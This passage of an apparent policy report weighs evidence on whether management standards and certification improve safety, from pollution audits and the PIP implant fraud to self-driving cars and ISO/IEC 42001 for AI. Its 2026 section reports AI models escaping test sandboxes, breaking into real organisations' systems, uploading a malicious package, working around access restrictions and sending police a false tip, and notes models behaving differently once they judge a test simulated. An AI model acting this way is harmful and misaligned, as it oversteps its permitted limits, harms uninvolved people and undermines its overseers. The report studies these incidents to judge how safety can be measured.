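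### Pollution

The evidence on ISO 14001 is similarly divided. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with weak swords*, studied more than 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution. They found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than the others, even after controlling for each facility's earlier emissions and legal record and trying to correct for the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to join. In a companion study of nearly 3,700 facilities, they found that certification also improved compliance with the Act.

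The "weak sword" in the title refers to the standard's weak monitoring and punishment. Potoski and Prakash expected some firms to join and then shirk, but they still found an average improvement. However, all these facilities were already subject to a pollution law enforced by inspectors and fines. ISO 14001 may help firms meet limits that someone else enforces, but that doesn't mean it could replace those limits.

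*The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance* followed 116 Swedish manufacturers for 12 years, 66 with an environmental management system and 50 without one. The comparison accounted for improvements firms had made before adopting the standard. Certified firms did not improve at a significantly different rate from the others in any of six environmental areas. They seemed to do somewhat better on energy and waste, and somewhat worse on air emissions. With so few firms, the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect.

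Firm size seems to matter for environmental performance, as it did for injuries. *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance* (Nemati, Zheng and Hu, 2019) examined toxic releases from American makers of transport equipment and concluded that encouraging certification might be an effective policy for large firms. A large manufacturer can assign full-time staff to the system, whereas the owner of a small one may write the manual in their spare time and rarely use it afterwards.

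### Certificates without the practice

Some of these conflicting results may arise because firms with identical certificates behave differently. Under nominal compliance, a firm holds the certificate and keeps the paperwork but doesn't change its daily practice. For example, a clerk may fill in the waste management logs just before the audit while the waste drums are still leaking.

Aravind and Christmann (2011) separated facilities that had implemented ISO 14001 thoroughly from those that had put little time or money into maintaining their systems. Ferron Vilchez (2016) reports that the low-effort group's environmental results did not differ significantly from those of uncertified facilities. The thorough implementers did better than uncertified facilities, but certified facilities as a whole did not.

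Small studies may detect no effect because only some certified firms apply the standard properly. If 40% of certified firms do so and cut their emissions by 15%, while the other 60% change nothing, the average cut is 6%. A study of a hundred firms would probably miss an effect that small, though a study of thousands might detect it. Selection also affects comparisons between thorough and careless firms, because managers who implement a standard thoroughly may be the ones who would have reduced pollution without it.

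Firms seem to decide how much to comply partly based on whether anyone will notice. *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2005) found that certified firms in China chose their level of compliance based on their own capabilities, what their customers wanted, how closely customers monitored them, and what penalties they expected from customers. An exporter whose largest buyer sends its own engineers therefore has more reason to follow its procedures every day than one whose buyers ask only for a copy of the certificate.

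Auditors can sometimes distinguish between certified firms with different safety records. According to the Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* (2019), injury rates differed between Canadian firms with low and high audit scores, although all of them had passed. Customers can't see this difference from the certificate, because a firm that barely passed receives the same one as a firm that did very well.

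### Who pays the auditor

In most certification schemes, the firm chooses its auditor and pays the fee. An auditor who reports many nonconformities gives the client more work and risks losing the contract to a more lenient competitor. Concern for reputation and checks by accreditation bodies can discourage leniency, but those bodies see only a small share of audits. Even honest audits can fail. Vitrano and Micheli cite research finding that safety audits had in some cases become "a ritual".

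An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much this arrangement matters. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. The researchers and the regulator took 473 plants and assigned about half of them at random to a new system, which ran for two years:

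1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant couldn't choose a lenient one.
2. A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
3. Independent engineers returned to some plants without telling the auditor and repeated the measurements. This is called a back-check.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the back-checks earned more.

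The other plants kept the old system, and their auditors reported that 7% of them exceeded the legal limit for particulates, such as soot and dust. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as if someone had written down a figure that would pass.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within a limit. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the earlier false reports were largely due to the auditors' incentives and not their competence.

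Random assignment removes the selection effect, so this is stronger evidence than any of the comparisons of certified firms. But the researchers changed several things together, so we can't tell whether independent payment would have worked without back-checks. Plants also had a reason to respond, because the regulator could close the worst offenders. The auditors were measuring smoke against a legal limit, so another engineer could repeat the measurement. It would be much harder to back-check an auditor's opinion that a company's risk reviews are adequate.

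### An honest audit of the wrong thing

A company can also deceive its auditor, as the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) did. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system since 1997, which allowed PIP to sell its implants across Europe. For years PIP filled most of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its documents. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons noticed that the implants ruptured unusually often. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received them, and PIP's founder later went to prison.

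TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance, which gave staff time to hide the industrial silicone and the records of it. It did not examine PIP's business records or have any implants tested. The purchase records might have shown that PIP was buying far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold, and a laboratory could have analysed an implant taken from a shop.

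A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland in a case that reached the CJEU as *Schmitt* (2017). The Court held that EU law at the time gave certifiers no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to take all necessary steps only once they had evidence that a device might not comply. TÜV Rheinland could therefore argue that it had done what the rules required, and French courts disagreed over whether it had been negligent.

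PIP committed fraud, which is rare, and no management system standard will stop a determined criminal. But the same audit would have missed an honest mistake, such as a supplier delivering the wrong gel under the right label. The EU now requires certifiers of the riskier medical devices to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of what they make.

### Information security

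Information security is the closest field to AI, but ISO/IEC 27001, its management standard, has no outcome study as good as those on injuries. Companies conceal or miss many breaches, and a company with good monitoring may report more breaches because it detects more. A certificate may also cover only one data centre, while attackers get in through another part of the company.

The British government reports that organisations with Cyber Essentials, its basic security certificate, make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. The scheme plausibly helps, because it requires specific technical protections such as firewalls and prompt software updates. But organisations that volunteer for a security certificate are probably more careful in other ways too, and because of this selection problem, the whole 92% can't be attributed to the scheme.

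Selection can also work in the opposite direction, with less trustworthy companies more likely to seek certification. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined websites that displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, which sold such seals, and found that they were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. This was because dubious companies had the most to gain from the seal and well-known companies had less need of it, while TRUSTe's requirements were too weak to keep the dubious companies out.

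### When process rules have worked

Rules about process can still be useful. In the 1990s, 14 American states required manufacturing plants to review how they used toxic chemicals and to set their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk, without prescribing a result. *Are management-based regulations effective?* compared just over 31,000 plants and found a measurable improvement in the environmental performance of those under such laws. The plants hadn't volunteered, so the usual selection effect doesn't apply, although states that passed these laws may have differed in other ways. Federal law also made plants publish their toxic releases every year, so neighbours and journalists could see whether the planning was working. The plants estimated those releases themselves, so they could have understated them.

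Public attention may also affect which outcomes improve. *Do Voluntary Programs Reduce Pollution?* compared countries from 1991 to 2005 and found that a 1% rise in ISO 14001 certificates went with a fall of about 0.064% in emissions of sulphur dioxide, an air pollutant. This implies that a country that doubled its certificates would emit roughly 4% less. The study found no significant link with water pollution. Its hypothesis was that firms, regulators and campaigners pay more attention to pollution that people can see. However, the water data covered only 72 countries, compared with 138 for sulphur dioxide, so a small effect would have been harder to detect.

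Independent inspection has better evidence behind it than voluntary certification. California's safety agency chooses some workplaces for inspection at random, so Toffel, Levine and Johnson could compare them with similar workplaces that the agency hadn't picked. Injury rates fell by 9.4% and injury costs by 26% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, according to ISHN's *Study: Workplace safety inspections save lives, don’t destroy jobs*. Employers didn't choose or pay the inspectors, who could impose fines.

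Results also depend on what a firm changes. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, found that engineering controls reduce injuries more than other approaches, especially when nobody at the workplace has to decide to use them. For example, a saw guard protects a tired worker who has forgotten the training. Programmes to improve the "safety climate", meaning shared attitudes to safety, had more modest effects. A management system can lead a firm to buy the guard or to hold a training session and record attendance, and either may satisfy the auditor.

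Standards seem most likely to change outcomes when someone can measure the harm, the auditor is independent of the firm, and a bad result has consequences for the firm. The Gujarat experiment met all three conditions. PIP's audits in practice lacked measurement and independence, because nobody tested the implants and the manufacturer paid the certifier. But Danish workplaces didn't improve after certification, even though Denmark counts severe accidents carefully, and Potoski and Prakash found improvement under a standard with weak sanctions. No one has varied the conditions one at a time to learn which matters most.

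ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't ensure any of these conditions by itself. A company chooses which harms to measure and usually pays its own auditor, and a customer may never ask for more than the certificate. The EU's quality management standard for AI, EN 18286, also lets the provider set the measurable goals, but it operates under a law that public authorities can enforce with fines, so it is more likely to change what companies do.

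## Can the effect of AI standards on safety be measured?

No published study appears to have compared the harm caused by AI developers with and without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The standard is only three years old, and there are few large developers. Several hold certificates, but these cover different parts of their businesses.

### Who is certified, and for what

Anthropic (2025) announced on 13 January that Schellman, an accredited certifier, had certified its AI management system. On a help page, Anthropic lists the certificate among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work.

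Microsoft's certificates cover particular products. Its Copilot assistant for office software has had one since March 2025, and the auditor found no nonconformities at the latest recertification, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*. Microsoft also has a certificate for a cloud service that offers other companies' models, including OpenAI's. Google Cloud has a certificate for its AI management system, and IBM has one for its Granite models.

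OpenAI is harder to classify. Its *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July, lists security and privacy certifications but not ISO/IEC 42001, though the company may still have that certificate. A researcher sorting developers into certified and uncertified would have to decide where OpenAI belongs, and whether a certificate for an office assistant makes Microsoft a certified developer.

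Some companies publish the exact scope of their certificates. ServiceNow, a business software company, has a certificate that covers only the management system behind its own AI products, in two named roles and under a dated statement of applicability.

### What happened in 2026

Claude models broke into real organisations' systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in tests built by an outside partner had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Anthropic reported, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it.

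The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had a similar problem in tests where it deliberately allowed internet access. Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, some on US government websites. Claude submitted a sensitive form it shouldn't have and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that one model had also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

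Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

Public descriptions of Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate don't make clear whether it covered the company's cybersecurity tests. If it did, a careful auditor might have asked how Anthropic checked its partner's test environments, because the standard covers suppliers. But the standard doesn't specifically require a company to prove that a test is cut off from the internet, so Anthropic could have complied and still missed the open connection.

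Nobody knows how many incidents there would have been without certification, so the incidents don't show that it failed. Models also became much better at hacking between the certification and the incidents, so more break-ins were likely even if the management system helped. Anthropic responded by searching for more cases, telling those affected and setting new requirements for partners. The standard asks for this sort of correction, but the response doesn't show that certification worked, because OpenAI also took strong corrective action and its compliance page doesn't list the standard.

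### How many incidents a study would need

Suppose that uncertified developers average one serious incident a year, and that certification cuts this to 0.8, the same 20% reduction that one American study found for workplace injuries. If incidents occur independently at a steady rate, the number of firm-years needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ − λ₂)²

Here λ₁ and λ₂ are the two yearly rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, the chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The result is 7.85 × 1.8 / 0.04, or about 353 firm-years in each group.

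The chairs of the EU code of practice expected only 5 to 15 companies to have models with systemic risk. With 15 companies, split evenly between certified and uncertified, the study would take 47 years. In three years, it could reliably detect only a fall of about two-thirds or more.

The effect is harder to measure if a certificate covers only half of the work in which incidents happen, because it would then cut the total by 10% instead of 20%. Clustering also makes it harder. The same partner had built the tests in all four of Anthropic's incidents, so they are closer to one independent event than to four. The table assumes that clustering triples the variance.

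| What the study counts | Yearly rates compared | Firm-years in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | 1.0 and 0.8 | 353 |
| The same, with half the work certified | 1.0 and 0.9 | 1,491 |
| The same as the first row, but clustered | 1.0 and 0.8 | 1,060 |
| Near misses | 20 and 16 | 18 |

The last row shows why safety researchers like to count near misses, such as a model that tries to leave its test environment but fails. If there are 20 near misses for every serious incident, the study can be 20 times smaller, and 15 companies could finish it in under three years. But this works only if certification reduces near misses and serious incidents in the same proportion. A company that blocks many harmless attempts but misses the rare dangerous one would look much safer than it is.

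### Giving every model the same test

Researchers could give every developer's model the same tests instead of waiting for incidents. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer Anthropic models did so about 30% of the time. A dozen runs of each model would be enough to detect a difference that large. Telling a 10% failure rate from an 8% one would take about 3,200 runs of each model, which is expensive but possible.

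More runs can't make up for a shortage of companies, though. Suppose developers' failure rates average 10% and typically vary by 4 percentage points for reasons unrelated to any standard, such as how they train their models. Detecting a 2-point effect of certification would then take 63 companies in each group, even if researchers measured every model perfectly. Measuring each company before and after certification helps because it keeps lasting differences between companies from affecting the comparison. If the changes in companies' failure rates vary by only 2 points, 16 companies in each group are enough.

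Tests also miss dangers that nobody thought of. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. In the simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better, or just differently, on a real network. Anthropic has since sensibly added such an exercise to its tests, but a good score on a test that developers have prepared for is weaker evidence about unfamiliar situations. An outside body would need to keep some tests secret and replace them regularly.

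### Why the safer company can look worse

Anthropic found its first three incidents because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search 141,006 test runs, and a company that hadn't searched would have reported none. That search missed some runs with internet access, and Anthropic found the fourth incident in August while gathering records for the non-profit METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

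Victims don't always notice either. The Philadelphia police missed the false tip sent on 18 July because their website had marked it as spam. They learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

In this invented example, Company B is safer but reports twice as many near misses.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses that happened | 100 | 80 |
| Share the company noticed | 30% | 75% |
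| Near misses reported | 30 | 60 |

Reported incident counts are especially misleading in studies of management standards, because these standards require companies to monitor their systems, and closer monitoring finds more incidents. Certification could reduce incidents and raise the number reported in the same year. To correct for this, one outside team would have to search every company's records with the same tools.

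The team would also need a rule for counting incidents. The incident database of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, covers access to three organisations' systems in a single entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Anthropic counts four incidents in all, over seven test runs. A study could therefore record one, four or seven events for the same company and problem.

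### Self-driving cars have outcome data

Self-driving cars have the best safety data of any use of AI. US regulators require companies to report crashes, and police and insurers keep records on human drivers. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, also publishes how far its cars travel.

Kusano and colleagues at Waymo used these figures in a 2025 article in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in similar vehicles, on similar roads and in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. They also had 96% fewer injury-causing collisions between vehicles at intersections, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%.

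The company had an interest in the result, but outsiders can check the crash reports. The comparison also has to allow for crashes that human drivers never report to the police. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re avoided that problem by counting liability claims over 25.3 million miles. It found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than for human drivers. Neither study covered enough miles to show much about deaths. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one in the distance Kusano and colleagues examined.

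These results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers, but they don't show that a standard made the cars safer. Waymo supports its decisions to deploy cars with a safety case, the kind of argument that UL 4600 calls for. Its engineers might have built equally safe cars without writing one. Isolating the effect of UL 4600 would require comparing companies that follow it with companies that don't. If cars have four injury crashes per million miles, detecting a 20% reduction would take about 88 million miles in each group, more than Waymo had driven in the study. If each group contained only one company, the difference could be due to better sensors or easier streets.

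Favourable collision statistics can miss serious safety failures. In September 2023, Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors, reported about 65% fewer collisions over its first million driverless miles than human taxi-app drivers would have had. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

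Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning but didn't clearly tell regulators. They played a video in meetings, sometimes over a poor internet connection, without explaining what it showed. Cruise's first crash report to the federal road safety agency left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and the company eventually admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

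A safety case could have covered this danger only if someone had thought to ask what the car should do if a person were underneath it. Collision rates couldn't have revealed the flaw, because the situation hadn't come up before. The false report also matters for research, because studies of driverless cars depend on companies' crash reports, and Cruise had a strong reason to leave out the worst detail.

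AI developers are starting to use the same method. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

### One system's journey through self-certification

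Researchers can also follow a single system through an assessment. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) does this with software that reads emotions from faces, built for an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's expression. The researchers used a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, because the European standards weren't ready.

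The researchers checked two of the catalogue's six dimensions, reliability and fairness. They ran out of time to check others that also carried medium risk.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy across four emotions | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Average confidence in an answer | 27% | 78.7% |
| Adjustable numbers in the model | About 1,700 | Over 300,000 |
| Age, sex and race labels on the images | None | Added |

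Existing documents gave the old model's accuracy but not its confidence. When the researchers tested the model, its confidence in its chosen answer was barely above 25%, the level expected if it had given each of the four emotions equal probability. An assessor who had read only the documents would have missed this.

Part of the 14-point gain in accuracy may come from an easier test, because the new test data included a third collection of photographs and a different mix of emotions. The new model also has nearly 200 times as many parameters, so it would probably have done better even without a catalogue. The assessment more clearly led to the labels, because the fairness questions couldn't be answered without them.

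If the new confidence figure of about 79% is an average over all answers, the new model is overconfident, because only 68% of its answers are correct. The old model was underconfident. Autischer and colleagues treated the increase in confidence as an improvement in reliability.

They also passed the system on fairness, although it was right for only 45.61% of faces aged 70 or over. They couldn't find more training images of older people, and older people weren't the installation's main audience. They said the gap would need fixing before the system could be certified for other uses. That is a reasonable judgement about an art installation, but the same people built the system, decided which gaps were acceptable and awarded the pass, and a different assessor might have refused it.

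### Experiments that could test a standard

That last possibility is easy to test. Researchers could plant faults in one system and its documents, such as a test set with almost nobody over 70, then give both to ten assessors who don't know each other's verdicts. They would count how many assessors found each fault and how often the verdicts matched.

Raw agreement can mislead. Suppose two assessors each pass 80% of requirements, and give the same verdict on 80% of them. Two people handing out passes at random at that rate would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A common measure called kappa expresses agreement as a share of the possible improvement over chance:

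(0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

The assessors achieved little more than a third of the possible improvement. A committee could run such a trial on a draft standard in a few weeks and rewrite the clauses that assessors disagreed on. The trial wouldn't show whether the standard prevents harm.

A regulator or funder could measure a standard's effect on safety by staggering its adoption. It might offer 36 makers of recruitment tools free help adopting EN 18286, and draw lots for which 12 start this year, next year and the year after. Every tool would take the same secret tests each quarter. Researchers would compare the first group's improvement with that of the companies still waiting, because better models would be improving the tools in both groups. They would have to start testing before the draw. They would also have to keep companies that dropped out in their original group, because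 the least careful might be the most likely to quit.

There are too few frontier developers for a randomized trial, but a large company could randomly choose which of its own teams adopt a standard first. Microsoft already certifies its products individually. Because the teams would share managers and tools, some of the benefit would spread to teams that had not yet adopted the standard, making it look less effective than it is.

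The EU's timetable allows a weaker version of the same comparison, because the high-risk duties start eight months earlier for uses such as hiring than for AI in products such as medical devices. Hiring tools and heart monitors differ in too many ways to compare directly, so researchers would need several years of earlier test results for both. Comparing hiring tools launched just before the duties start with those launched just after would also be unreliable, because companies can choose when to launch.

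Random audits would measure the effect of checking providers rather than the effect of the standard itself. A regulator could randomly choose half of the certified providers, repeat their accuracy tests without warning, and compare both halves on a common test a year later. The experiment on polluting factories in Gujarat suggests that firms can change their behavior when independent auditors inspect them and someone else rechecks the auditors' work. The first round would also help estimate how many certified providers overstate their accuracy. If 20 of 100 randomly chosen providers had done so, the true share would probably be between 13% and 29%.
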